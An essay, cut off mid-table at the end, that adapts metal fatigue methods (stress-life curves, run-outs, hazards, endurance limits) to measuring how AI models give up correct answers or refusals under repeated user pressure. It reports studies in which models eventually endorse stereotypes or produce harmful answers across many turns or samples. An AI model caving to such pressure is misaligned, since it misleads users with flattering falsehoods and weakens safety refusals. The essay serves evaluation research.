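# Stress-life curves and endurance limits as a model for testing AI under repeated pressure

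## How metal fatigue is tested and what the AI counterpart would be

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes abandon a correct answer or a justified refusal because a user keeps objecting, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A model that holds its position at the first objection may give it up at the twentieth, and a single pass rate cannot show this. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked each of several models 100 questions that assumed a stereotype. Another model played a user who kept arguing for the stereotype for up to 25 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had endorsed the stereotype in none of the 100 conversations by turn 5 and in 18 by turn 20. Its pass rate would therefore have been 100% in a test that stopped at turn 5 and 82% in one that stopped at turn 20.

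An axle can carry a load once without visible harm and break after carrying it a million times, because small cracks form and each load lengthens them a little. To measure this process, called fatigue, engineers load specimens at several levels of stress, count how many loads each one survives, and check whether some stress is low enough never to break the metal. The same procedure could in principle be used to test a language model, with pressure in place of stress. Pressure means any input that pushes a model to give up a correct or safe position without giving it a good reason to. Pointing out a real mistake doesn't count as pressure, even if the user is rude.

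### Wöhler's axles and the basic test

The method goes back to August Wöhler, who managed the rolling stock of a railway between Berlin and Breslau. According to von Mackensen's encyclopedia entry *Wöhler, August*, the Prussian minister of commerce put him on a commission in 1852 to find out why axles broke and trains derailed. According to *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996), explanations for the breakages included crystallization of the metal through vibration and the earth's magnetism.

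Wöhler first measured how much axles bent in service. Over 22,000 km of journeys, a scriber scratched the axle's bending onto a zinc plate, recording the largest bend of each trip. He expected an axle to run 200,000 miles before its bearings wore out, and he estimated that bends this large occurred less than once a mile. An axle was therefore safe if it could survive 200,000 of them. This requirement specifies both a load and a number of repetitions, and a strength test under a single steady pull can't show how many repetitions an axle will survive.

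He then built machines that bent and twisted specimens, in some cases millions of times. By 1870 he had concluded that repeated stresses can break a metal even when each is below the stress that would break it in one pull. He found that amplitude matters most, meaning how far the stress swings up and down in each load cycle (one complete swing).

*Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (Meeker, Escobar and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic test. A machine loads a specimen at one fixed amplitude until it breaks or reaches a number of cycles that the tester chose beforehand. The tester repeats this with new specimens and at other amplitudes. One of the paper's data sets covers 72 specimens of a titanium alloy at four amplitudes, from 60,000 to 90,000 pounds per square inch. At the lowest amplitude, 28 of the 37 specimens had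 not broken when their tests ended, after between 30 million and 46.5 million cycles.

Each of those 28 specimens is a run-out, meaning it had not failed when the test stopped. Statisticians call its lifetime right-censored because it is known only to exceed the number of cycles completed. Meeker and colleagues complain that engineers from the 1950s to the 1970s often ignored run-outs or treated them as failures, and that some still do. Ignoring them in the titanium data would mean judging the alloy by only the nine of 37 specimens that broke, which would make its life look far shorter than it is.

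Engineers plot stress on the vertical axis and cycles to failure on the horizontal axis, often both on logarithmic scales. The stress-life curve, or S-N curve (S for stress, N for number of cycles), is a line through the results, for instance through the number of cycles by which half the specimens at each stress have broken. It falls from left to right because specimens last longer at lower stress. *An Investigation of the Fatigue of Metals* (Moore and Kommers, 1921) credits Wöhler with this plot. But Schütz, who goes through Wöhler's papers in more detail, writes that Wöhler published only tables and that his successor Spangenberg drew the curves.

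If the curve flattens, an engineer may infer an endurance limit, also called a fatigue limit, which is a stress below which the metal would never fail, however many cycles it went through. No test can run forever, so the evidence for such a limit consists of the shape of the curve and run-outs, which are specimens that had not broken when the test stopped. Moore and Kommers judged the limit "an assumption rather than a proved fact", and engineers still dispute whether metals have one.

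### Hazards and the survival curve

A point on a stress-life curve gives one typical life at one stress. It leaves out when the various failures came. For that, statisticians use the hazard, which is the probability of failing at a given repetition among cases that have survived until then. The survival curve shows the share of cases still intact after each repetition, and it follows from the hazards by multiplication. If h₁ is the hazard at the first repetition, h₂ at the second and so on, the share surviving t repetitions is

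S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

Take 100 invented conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer on four successive turns:

| Turn | Intact before the turn | Failures on the turn | Hazard | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 54 | 27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The last figure is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50. Turns 2 and 3 have 18 failures each, but the hazard rises because fewer conversations remain. The 27 that last through turn 4 are run-outs. A model that failed in 73 conversations on turn 1 and in none afterwards would also have a 27% pass rate after four turns, but its hazard would be 0.73 on turn 1 and zero after that. A user who got past the first challenge would see no later failures with that model, while the model in the table fails by turn 4 in 70% of the conversations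 that pass turn 1.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, argue that static scores cannot distinguish a model that fails at once from one that stays stable for many turns and then degrades. They tested nine models on 700 questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and followed each through up to eight challenges. They measured the time to the first wrong answer and treated conversations still correct after eight challenges as right-censored.

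In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied the same statistics to pressure that comes from a task. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. They too object to success rates that record only how a run ended. Researchers have therefore already applied the statistical part of a fatigue test to language models, but neither experiment set out to find a typical life at each of several measured levels of pressure, as a Wöhler curve requires.

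### What corresponds to what

| Metal test | Language-model test |
|---|---|
| Material | A model with fixed settings and instructions |
| Specimen | One conversation, starting from a correct or safe position |
| Stress amplitude | Pressure level: how strong one application of pressure is, on a stated scale |
| Load cycle | Repetition: one application of pressure |
| Fracture | Failure: the first reply that meets a written criterion for having given up the position |
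| Run-out | A conversation without a failure when the test stops |
| Stress-life curve | Pressure-life curve: for each pressure level, the number of repetitions by which a stated share of conversations has failed |
| Endurance limit | A pressure level below which failure never comes, however many repetitions |

In the invented example, half the conversations had failed by turn 4. That test would supply one point on a pressure-life curve, four repetitions at the level of pressure the user applied. The tester would have to repeat the test at milder and harsher levels to plot the rest of the curve.

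The specimen has to be sound at the start, which for a model means that its first answer is correct. Li and colleagues dropped conversations with a wrong first answer. Tang and colleagues counted them as collapses on turn 1, but also reported their number separately. On questions with a false factual premise, that number ranged from 2 in 100 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 52 in 100 for a small open model without chat training. Li and colleagues' rule is better for a pressure-life curve, because a model cannot abandon a correct answer it never gave.

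Fracture is easy to see in a metal specimen, but in a conversation the tester has to define failure. In SPINE, a judge model scored every reply from 4 (holds the correct position and rejects the false premise) down to 0, and only a 0 counted as collapse. A reply scored 0 only if it asserted the false premise in the model's own voice, without conditions. A reply that mostly agreed with the user and buried the correct position scored 1 and counted as survival. Counting the 1s as failures would give shorter lives from the same transcripts. The judge also adds some error. A human annotator who labelled 100 turns agreed with it on 88% of them.

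Unlike a broken axle, a model may also recover, returning to the right answer one turn after leaving it. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) counts the first switch as permanent, whatever the model answers later. This rule suits a survival curve, which can never rise, but it hides recoveries.

### Where the correspondence strains

The largest difference between metal fatigue and its AI counterpart is where the damage could be. A fatigue crack is a change in the metal itself, and rest does not heal it. A conversation changes the context, which is the text a model reads when it replies, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. In SPINE, each reply depends only on the visible history of the conversation. If twenty objections wear a model down, the wear must therefore be in the context, and a new conversation removes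 it completely unless a memory feature carries over notes from earlier ones.

Even within a single conversation, earlier pressure can fall outside the model's input. Tang and colleagues gave their three Olmo models, which had a short input limit, only the ten most recent turns. An objection on turn 3 could then influence turn 20 only through the replies it had helped shape in between.

A tester of models can also copy the same starting state without limit, which a metallurgist cannot do, because steel specimens differ slightly and each breaks only once. The tester can start ten thousand identical conversations with one model and one opening question, and they will diverge mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. The tester can even copy a conversation at turn 10 and continue it in a hundred ways, as though an engineer could duplicate a half-cracked axle. However, ten thousand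 runs of one question give a precise result only for that question and don't show how the model would handle others.

Finally, pressure on an AI has no natural unit. Stress in metal is force divided by area, so 80,000 pounds per square inch is twice 40,000 on any machine, but nobody can say in the same sense that an appeal to expert opinion is twice as strong as a polite doubt. Li and colleagues used eight kinds of challenge, which they describe as ranging from mild uncertainty to strong social pressure, but did not place them on a numerical scale.

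SPINE departs further from the basic test, which keeps the amplitude fixed. Its simulated user chose from 24 tactics and had to make a new argument every turn, so the strength of the pressure may have changed between turns. Engineers handle mixed loads with a damage sum. For each kind of load, they divide the number of repetitions applied by the number that would cause failure under that load alone, then add the results. To do this, they must first test each kind of load separately.

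### Fresh-start and continued repetition

Twenty repetitions can mean twenty new conversations or twenty turns of one conversation. In the first case, called fresh-start repetition, the tester repeats a request and the model has no record of earlier attempts. In the second, called continued repetition, the model can see every earlier exchange.

Repeating a test from a fresh start reveals failures that a single attempt misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports tests of five models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, four of the five models answered harmfully on fewer than 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, 6 to 60 times as many requests drew at least one harmful answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), based on 100 samples for each prompt and setting,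 likewise concludes that three samples or fewer cannot establish reliability.

Broadwater (2026) borrows engineers' vocabulary for this kind of test in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define a lifetime as the number of answers a model generates before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis to estimate it because an unsafe answer may not appear in as many attempts as a tester can practically run.

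These lifetimes resemble fatigue lives, but the model does not wear out. It is in the same state on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first, so for a given request and settings, the chance of failure is the same on every attempt. A failure on attempt 9,000 is a rare event that took many attempts to occur.

Effects can accumulate only when the repetition continues within the same conversation. A small concession on turn 6 becomes part of what the model reads on turn 7, which may raise the hazard, meaning the chance that the model gives in on that turn. The hazard may also fall, because the model also reads its six firm restatements of the correct answer.

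A growing total of failures does not by itself show whether the hazard per turn is constant or rising. With a constant hazard of 1% per turn, about 18% of conversations would fail by turn 20, which is the figure Tang and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Terra. But it would also have produced about five failures in the first five turns, and they found none. The hazard therefore probably rose after the opening turns. Accumulation could explain the rise, but so could a change of tactics by the simulated user.

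## What a century of metal testing found about curves and limits

In 1910, forty years after Wöhler drew his conclusions about repeated stress, Basquin proposed a formula for the stress-life curve. Meeker and colleagues call it the simplest and most widely used model of fatigue life:

N = A × S^(−B)

N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress amplitude, and A and B are constants estimated from the data. Suppose an invented metal with B = 10 lasts 100,000 cycles at 100 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch). At 80 ksi it lasts 100,000 × (100/80)^10 cycles, or about 931,000, and at 50 ksi it lasts about 102 million. Halving the stress multiplies this metal's life by 2^10, or 1,024, whatever the starting stress.

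In logarithms, Basquin's relation becomes log N = log A − B log S, a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The line never levels off, so a metal that followed the relation exactly would eventually break at any stress above zero and would have no endurance limit.

Stromeyer added a limit in 1914 by subtracting a constant g from the stress:

log N = b₀ + b₁ log(S − g), for S greater than g

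The constant b₁ is negative, so life still falls as stress rises, but only the stress above g shortens it. As S falls towards g, log(S − g) falls without bound, and multiplying it by the negative b₁ makes log N rise without bound. At g and below, the metal never fails.

The table compares the Basquin metal with an invented Stromeyer metal that has an endurance limit of 50 (b₀ = 10.1 and b₁ = −3, with base-10 logarithms). The two metals have the same life at a stress of 100.

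| Stress | Life under Basquin's relation | Life under Stromeyer's relation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 80 | 931,000 | 463,000 |
| 70 | 3.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 60 | 17 million | 12.5 million |
| 55 | 39 million | 100 million |
| 51 | 84 million | 12.5 billion |
| 50 | 102 million | infinite |

At stresses between 100 and 60, the two lives never differ by more than a factor of about 2.3, and a few specimens at each stress could easily scatter by more than that. The difference becomes obvious only near the limit, where tests take longest. At 100 cycles per second, a machine would need about four years to apply 12.5 billion cycles. Most specimens tested at the stresses that could reveal a limit therefore end as run-outs.

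### Three materials whose curves bend

Meeker and colleagues analyse three sets of test results. The first comes from panels of a layered carbon-fibre and epoxy composite. The testers bent 125 specimens, 25 at each of five stress levels, until they fractured or the test ended. Ten specimens were run-outs, all at the two lowest levels. On logarithmic axes, the results bend away from a straight line because lives at low stress grow faster than Basquin's relation predicts.

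The titanium alloy's curve bends more strongly. Researchers tested about half of the specimens at the lowest stress because they expected a smaller share to fail there, and divided the rest almost equally among the three higher levels.

The third material is nitinol, an alloy of nickel and titanium that manufacturers use in implants such as heart valves. Testers bent nitinol wires in a salt solution at body temperature and stopped at one billion cycles. They controlled strain (how far the material stretches relative to its length) instead of stress. Of the 66 wires, 46 broke and 20 were run-outs. The curve for nitinol also bends strongly.

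Meeker and colleagues describe such bending as ubiquitous, especially in tests at low stress. They attribute it to a change in how the material deforms. At high stress, each cycle leaves some permanent deformation in the metal, and the stress-life curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. At lower stress, the deformation becomes purely elastic, so the metal springs back completely, and lives become much longer. Basquin's relation therefore works mainly for tests at fairly high stress. An engineer who extends it to low stress will usually predict lives that are too short, which is an error on the safe side.

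A stress-life curve can bend without ever becoming flat. For nitinol, Meeker and colleagues used the Coffin–Manson relation, which adds two Basquin-type terms, one for permanent deformation and one for elastic deformation. The sum bends in the same direction as Stromeyer's curve but never stops falling, so it has no endurance limit. An engineer who sees life lengthen rapidly at low stress can't tell from that alone which kind of curve the metal follows.

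The nitinol results also show how a single curve can misrepresent a material. At a strain of 0.56%, five wires broke early and five others broke much later. The early fractures mostly began at inclusions, small foreign particles in the metal. The median life falls between the two groups, where no wire broke.

The two clusters also inflated the estimated scatter at lower strains, where the fitted curve then matched the results poorly. This matters for heart valves, which must survive about 600 million beats in 15 years. Meeker and colleagues estimate that 10% of wires would break by that point at a strain of 0.10%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.13%. But the lowest strain tested was 0.28%, so the estimate depends on extending the curve from the region where it fitted badly. The researchers mention a mixture model, with a separate distribution for each group of failures, as an alternative.

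### Why lives scatter more at low stress

In all three materials, the lives of specimens tested at the same stress varied more when that stress was low. Meeker and colleagues connect this to the bend in the curve through fatigue strength, the stress at which a specimen would fail after a given number of cycles. Testers can't observe fatigue strength directly, because they choose the stress and then see when the specimen breaks. But they can use the lives of many specimens, tested at several stresses, to estimate how fatigue strength varies.

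Specimens' strengths usually vary by about the same percentage at any number of cycles. Meeker and colleagues show six data sets in which the vertical spread of the points (stress) is roughly constant, while the horizontal spread (life) grows at low stress. Lives spread out there because the curve is nearly flat, so a small difference in strength changes a specimen's life much more than it does where the curve is steep.

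For example, suppose that in the invented Stromeyer metal with a limit of 50, any load affects a weak specimen as though it were 5% higher and a strong specimen as though it were 5% lower. At a stress of 100, the weak specimen lasts 75,000 cycles and the strong one 137,000, or 1.8 times as long. At 60, they last 5.7 million and 36 million cycles, so the strong one lasts 6.4 times as long. At 52, the weak specimen lasts 128 million cycles and the strong one never breaks, because the load affects it like a stress of 49.4, below the limit. Under Basquin's relation with B = 10, the strong specimen would last 2.7 times as long at every stress.

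A tester needs more specimens at low stress, where each test also takes longer. Fatigue lives vary more there, so a few specimens give a poor estimate of the typical life, and run-outs (tests stopped before the specimen fails) leave some lives unknown.

### Quantile curves and the weakest specimens

An average life is of little use to engineers who must prevent the first failure, so they draw quantile curves. Each curve shows the number of cycles by which a given share of specimens has failed at each stress. The 0.50 curve gives the median life, and the 0.10 curve, which lies to its left, gives the life by which one specimen in ten has failed. The 0.10 curve also gives the strength at a chosen number of cycles, meaning the stress at which one specimen in ten would have failed by then.

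US rules use a far more extreme quantile for the turbine disks in commercial jet engines. The manufacturer must state a safe life, in flights, after which the airline retires the disk. This limit must be low enough to give 95% confidence that at least 999 disks in 1,000 would last longer. Engineers calculate it by testing small pieces of the alloy, estimating a lower-tail quantile curve, and combining that curve with the stresses they expect at critical points in the disk. Implanted medical devices usually face a milder requirement of 95% confidence that more than 90% survive the design life.

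Few laboratories test a thousand specimens to find the weakest one, so they fit a probability distribution to the lives they have measured and extend it into the tail. The usual choices are the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of life follows a bell curve, and the Weibull distribution. The lognormal has a physical justification when a single crack grows until the metal breaks, and the Weibull has one when many cracks grow at once and the first to get through causes the failure, as can happen along a wire. Meeker and colleagues compared the two on nine data sets. The Weibull fitted all four sets from wires well, and the lognormal was better for the other five. They recommend trying both when the data don't settle the choice, because two distributions that agree near the median can differ in the tail.

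The staircase method, a common way to measure fatigue strength, gives little information about the tail. The tester fixes a number of cycles, say 10 million, and tests one specimen at a time, lowering the stress one step for the next specimen if this one breaks early and raising it one step if it survives. The tests soon move up and down around the stress at which half the specimens fail, so the method estimates the median strength efficiently.

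This concentration around the median is also a weakness, because it leaves little data on the weakest specimens. Suppose that strengths at 10 million cycles follow a bell curve with a median of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the tester moves in steps of 3. One specimen in a thousand has a strength below about 50.7. To go straight down from 60 to a test at 51, the tester would have to see failures at 60, 57 and 54 in succession. Their probabilities are 50%, 16% and 2.3%, so this happens less than once in 500 attempts. Nearly all the tests take place close to 60, so any statement about the weakest specimen in a thousand depends on assuming that the bell curve continues unchanged at stresses where the tester ran very few tests.

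The usual analysis of such tests also ignores the failure times. A specimen that broke after 50,000 cycles counts the same as one that broke after nine million. Meeker and colleagues object that this wastes information and limits the range of lifetimes for which testers can estimate strength. They recommend fitting a complete stress-life model to all the data.

### The dispute over endurance limits

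Engineers widely believe that steel and some titanium alloys have an endurance limit and that softer metals such as aluminium and copper do not. For aluminium, they instead quote the stress it can withstand for a stated number of cycles, such as 500 million. Steel tests conventionally end at about 10 million cycles, and engineers treat a stress that specimens survive for that long as one they would survive forever.

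Claude Bathias, a French fatigue researcher, rejected this inference for metals generally. In *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials* (1999), he wrote that the shape of the curve beyond 10 million cycles was mostly unknown. He also criticized setting safety margins from an average endurance limit and its standard deviation. He thought only tests between one million and 10 billion cycles could provide a safer basis.

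Such tests had become practical because piezoelectric machines could vibrate a specimen more than 16,000 times per second, fast enough to apply 10 billion cycles in less than a week. A machine running at 50 cycles per second would need over six years. Bathias used this accelerated method to test several alloys from the aircraft and space industries.

Bathias (2000) found that the stress a metal could withstand for a billion cycles was lower than the stress it could withstand for a million, by about 10% for steels and 30% for alloys based on aluminium or nickel. He also tested a nickel alloy containing inclusions of two sizes at 450°C and found no endurance limit up to a billion cycles.

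The 10% drop for steel means that a short test can overstate the limit, but it is modest for a thousandfold increase in cycles. Some of the drop may come before 10 million cycles, where a conventional test would detect it. The 30% drop for aluminium and nickel alloys is large enough that a design based on a million cycles could be seriously unsafe over a billion.

Mughrabi and Antolovich (2016), in *A tribute to Claude Bathias*, credit him with proving experimentally that no fatigue limit exists in the very-high-cycle range, and with verifying that a specimen in this range spends most of its life before a crack starts. An engineer who inspects such a specimen for cracks could therefore find nothing wrong for most of its life. Meeker and colleagues (2024) still describe belief in fatigue limits for hard metals as widespread and cite Bathias as a dissenter.

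Bathias found that steel specimens can fail after more than 10 million cycles, which undermines the rule that a specimen that survives that many will survive forever. His results don't prove the title of his 1999 paper, "There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials", because a metal might fail after a billion cycles at one stress and still have an endurance limit at a lower one. A true limit is no easier to prove, since a curve that is flat up to 10 billion cycles could fall later.

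The titanium results show that run-outs can be weak evidence of an endurance limit. At the lowest stress, 28 of the 37 specimens were run-outs, yet Meeker and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for a limit and estimated that 97.5% of specimens would eventually fail at that stress. The 95% interval runs from 71% to 99.97%, so the share that would last forever could be anywhere from practically zero to 29%. Even this range assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape far beyond the longest test.

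Engineers can often avoid the question of whether a metal has an endurance limit, because a part only has to last for a finite time. A heart valve has to last 600 million cycles, and a turbine disk has to last until its retirement date. Meeker and colleagues point out that a formula with an endurance limit can give valid results even if the metal has none, as long as the formula fits the data and the engineer doesn't use it for stresses lower than those tested.

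### A separate limit for each specimen

Stromeyer's relation gives every specimen of a metal the same limit. Meeker and colleagues consider this unreasonable even if limits exist, because specimens differ in surface finish, in the stresses that manufacturing leaves inside them, and in their surroundings. A deep scratch could let a crack start at a stress that a polished specimen would withstand.

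Pascual and Meeker (1997), in *Analysis of Fatigue Data with Runouts*, kept a single limit but allowed lives to vary more at some stresses than at others. They fitted the model to data from a nickel alloy and calculated a confidence interval for the limit. They also used simulated data to study how the length of a test affects the estimates, which matters in practice when most of the evidence about a limit comes from specimens that have not failed.

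The random fatigue-limit model gives each specimen its own limit. Pascual (1997), in *Estimating Fatigue Curves With the Random Fatigue-Limit Model*, which appeared in a journal under Pascual's and Meeker's names in 1999, fitted this model to several sets of fatigue data. For specimen i, the formula is

log Nᵢ = b₀ + b₁ log(Sᵢ − gᵢ) + eᵢ

The term gᵢ is the specimen's own limit, and eᵢ is the remaining random variation among specimens with the same limit. The formula applies when the stress is above gᵢ; otherwise the specimen never fails. Statistical Engineering's *Mathematical Formulation of the RFL Model* attributes the differences in gᵢ to inherent but unknown qualities of each specimen.

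Ignoring other variation, three specimens with limits of 45, 50 and 55, but otherwise like the invented Stromeyer metal, would last about 75,000, 100,000 and 137,000 cycles at a stress of 100. At 52, the first would last 36 million cycles, the second would last 1.6 billion, and the third would never break. Differences in the limit affect lifetime far more at low stress than at high stress. The model therefore produces both the bend in the curve and the wider scatter at low stress, without a separate rule for how scatter changes with stress.

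It also means that an engineer has to define a safe stress by the share of specimens whose limits are above it. In the example, a stress of 52 would eventually break two of the specimens but not the third. If the limits follow a lognormal distribution, one of the shapes that Pascual and Meeker tried, no stress above zero is safe for every specimen, even though each one has an endurance limit. With a median limit of 50 and a standard deviation of about 5%, one specimen in a thousand would have a limit below 43.

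Engineers can't measure an individual specimen's limit directly. A broken specimen shows that its limit was below the test stress, but not by how much, and nobody can test it again at a lower stress. A run-out may have been tested below its limit, or it may have been about to break. Engineers have to infer the distribution of limits from the pattern of specimen lives, so the evidence is weakest at the lower end, where they need it most.

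### Mishandled run-outs and other errors

Some of the errors that Meeker and colleagues criticize can change a result completely. Suppose a tester loads ten specimens at the same stress. Four break, after one, two, three and four million cycles, and six are still intact when the test stops at 10 million.

The average life is 2.5 million cycles if the tester drops the run-outs, and seven million if the tester counts them as failures at 10 million. Both figures are too low, since six of the ten specimens lasted longer than 10 million cycles. Under the simplest assumption, a constant hazard, the correct estimate is the total cycles applied to all ten specimens (70 million) divided by the number of failures (four), or 17.5 million. Real metals rarely have a constant hazard, so an engineer would use a more realistic distribution, but would still treat each run-out as a specimen that survived at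 least 10 million cycles.

Maximum likelihood chooses the curve under which the observed results would have been most probable. Each broken specimen contributes the probability of failing when it did, and each run-out, a specimen still unbroken when its test ended, contributes the probability of surviving at least that long. The calculation can therefore include run-outs without inventing failure times for them. Meeker and colleagues warn against using ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, when the data contain run-outs, because it needs an exact failure time for every specimen.

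Another error is to reverse the roles of stress and life. Engineers often want to know which stress a part can withstand for a given number of cycles, so some fit a regression that predicts stress from life. But the tester chose the stresses, and only the lives varied at random. Meeker and colleagues show how to derive strength from a model of life, or life from a model of strength. They prefer the second approach when the curve bends, because a constant spread in strength then produces the growing spread in lives automatically.

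Later analysis cannot fix some mistakes in planning a test. In the nitinol data, results at some strain levels varied suspiciously little compared with the overall scatter. Meeker and colleagues suggest that the testers may not have randomized the wires' batches, the test machines, or where on the spool they cut the wires. If all the wires tested at one strain come from the same part of a spool, their similar results may reflect where they were cut rather than the strain. Testers should therefore randomly assign specimens to stress levels and randomize the order of the tests.

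These errors persist partly because engineering standards and handbooks, according to Meeker and colleagues, still recommend statistical methods from the late 1940s to the late 1960s.

Testers of language models can handle run-outs and use quantile curves as metal testers do, since neither method depends on how metal cracks. The metal evidence gives no reason to expect a language model to have an endurance limit, but it shows that a long series of survivals would not prove that one exists.

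## Whether a model could have a safe level of pressure: the arguments from probability

No finite test can prove that an endurance limit exists, but probability theory can show which assumptions would allow one or rule it out. Whether one is possible depends on how the system picks the model's words and on how the hazard (the chance that the model fails on the next repetition if it hasn't failed yet) changes with repetition.

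### Fresh starts and a constant hazard

In fresh-start repetition the hazard is the same number p on every attempt. The chance of getting through one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure within n attempts is therefore

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt starts fresh and has a probability p = 0.001 of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and over 99.99% within 10,000. Lowering p delays failure but doesn't prevent it. At p = one in a million, half of all test series would have failed by about attempt 693,000. An endurance limit for repeated fresh attempts therefore requires p to be exactly zero.

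A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so no token has probability zero. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that every finite text therefore has a nonzero probability after any prompt. That includes every reply in which the model gives up its position. If the system draws tokens from these probabilities without altering them, p is above zero at every pressure level, and a strict limit is impossible.

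A nonzero probability of failure may be far too small to matter in practice. Suppose the only failing reply has ten tokens, the first with a probability of one in a million and the other nine with a probability of one half each. Then p, the probability of failure on each attempt, is about two in a billion, and half of all series would last beyond about 355 million attempts.

Many systems don't draw from the full vocabulary. Top-k sampling considers only the k most probable tokens at each position. Nucleus sampling considers the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Welleck and colleagues proved that all three can permanently exclude a token even though the model always gives it some probability. They constructed a network in which the end-of-text token always ranks last, so the text never ends.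 Their experiments with trained models suggest that endless texts also occur in practice. The same mechanism could prevent failure, since p is exactly zero if every failing reply requires a token outside the permitted set.

A multiple-choice question shows how this could create a sharp limit. Suppose the system uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.97. That letter fills the permitted set alone, so the hazard is zero. If a small increase in pressure lowers the correct letter to 0.94 and raises a wrong one to 0.04, the set then includes both, and the hazard jumps from zero to 0.04/0.98, or about 4%. A tester could confirm this limit directly by reading the probabilities for a single letter. But nobody can list all the permitted routes through a reply of several hundred tokens, and a zero hazard produces the same run-outs as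 a very small one.

Under greedy decoding, an identical request gets an identical reply, provided the computation is exactly reproducible. The hazard is then either 0 or 1, and the first attempt shows which. This is a strict limit, but it covers only one exact wording, so a request with one word changed has to be tested separately.

### When the hazard changes during a conversation

When pressure continues within a conversation, each turn has its own hazard h, the probability that the model fails on that turn if it has not failed before. The share of conversations still intact is the product of 1 − h over all turns so far. For an endurance limit to exist, this share must level off above zero as the conversation gets longer.

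Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved the condition for a language model's text to be certain to end at some point. At each step a text either ends or continues, just as a conversation under pressure either fails or survives. Applied to such conversations, their theorem implies that some survive for ever exactly when no single hazard reaches 1 and the hazards have a finite sum. This is because 1 − h is close to e^(−h) when the hazard h is small, so the surviving share is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which is positive if the sum is finite and zero if it is infinite.

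Compare two invented hazards that both start at 10% and fall towards zero. One is 0.1/t² on turn t, and the other is 0.1/t.

| Turns completed | Share intact, hazard 0.1/t² | Share intact, hazard 0.1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 59.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.4% | 46.9% |
| 1 million | 84.3% | 23.5% |
| No end | 84.3% | 0% |

Suppose a conversation that hasn't yet failed has a 0.1/t² chance of failing at turn t. These chances add up to only about 0.16 over all turns, so most conversations never fail. If the chance is 0.1/t instead, the sum grows without bound and every conversation eventually fails. Half would fail by about turn 530, but 1% would still be intact after 50 billion billion turns.

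A hazard above zero on every turn therefore does not guarantee failure. Du and colleagues describe a small network whose chance of ending its text at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This chance is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that only about 70% of the texts ever end. In a second example, the chance is 1/(t + 1), which also approaches zero, but slowly enough that every text ends.

Du and colleagues prove a stronger result for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They show that the probability of the token that ends a text never falls below a fixed positive value, however long the text gets. Each layer of a transformer forms weighted averages of its inputs, and an average cannot be larger than the largest input. The other operations are continuous, so they also keep outputs within a limited range when the inputs are. The final scores therefore stay within fixed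 bounds, and softmax converts them into probabilities that stay above a fixed positive value.

The proof applies to every token, so each token's probability has a floor above zero. Every reply of a given length therefore has one too, including a reply that gives up the position. The hazard in a continued conversation then can't shrink towards zero like 0.1/t². It stays above some positive number, so the hazards sum to infinity and the model eventually fails. With sampling from the full vocabulary, a strict endurance limit is as impossible in one long conversation as it is across fresh starts. The argument is simpler for a model that reads only a limited number of recent tokens. There are finitely many texts of that length and each gives a positive hazard, so the smallest of those hazards is the floor.

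The floor could easily be too low to matter in practice. If every token had a probability of at least one in a million, a given ten-token failing reply would have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶⁰. Conversations end long before a failure that improbable would be likely to occur, so a formula in which some conversations never fail can still describe all real conversations.

### A model in which each turn shifts the odds

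The sum of the hazards depends on what each exchange does to the next one. The following model is an illustration and not a published result. It assumes that each turn adds a fixed amount d to the log-odds of failing, which is the logarithm of the chance of failing divided by the chance of surviving:

log[hₜ / (1 − hₜ)] = −7 + d × t

Log-odds of −7 mean a hazard of about 0.09%. If d is positive, each exchange makes failure at the next one more likely, for instance because the model's replies contain small concessions. If d is negative, each refusal makes the next refusal more likely.

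| Change per turn (d) | Hazard on turn 25 | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 | Half have failed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 62% | 1.2% | 99% | turn 18 |
| +0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 10% | turn 44 |
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 2.3% | turn 761 |
| −0.1 | 0.007% | 0.3% | 0.8% | never |

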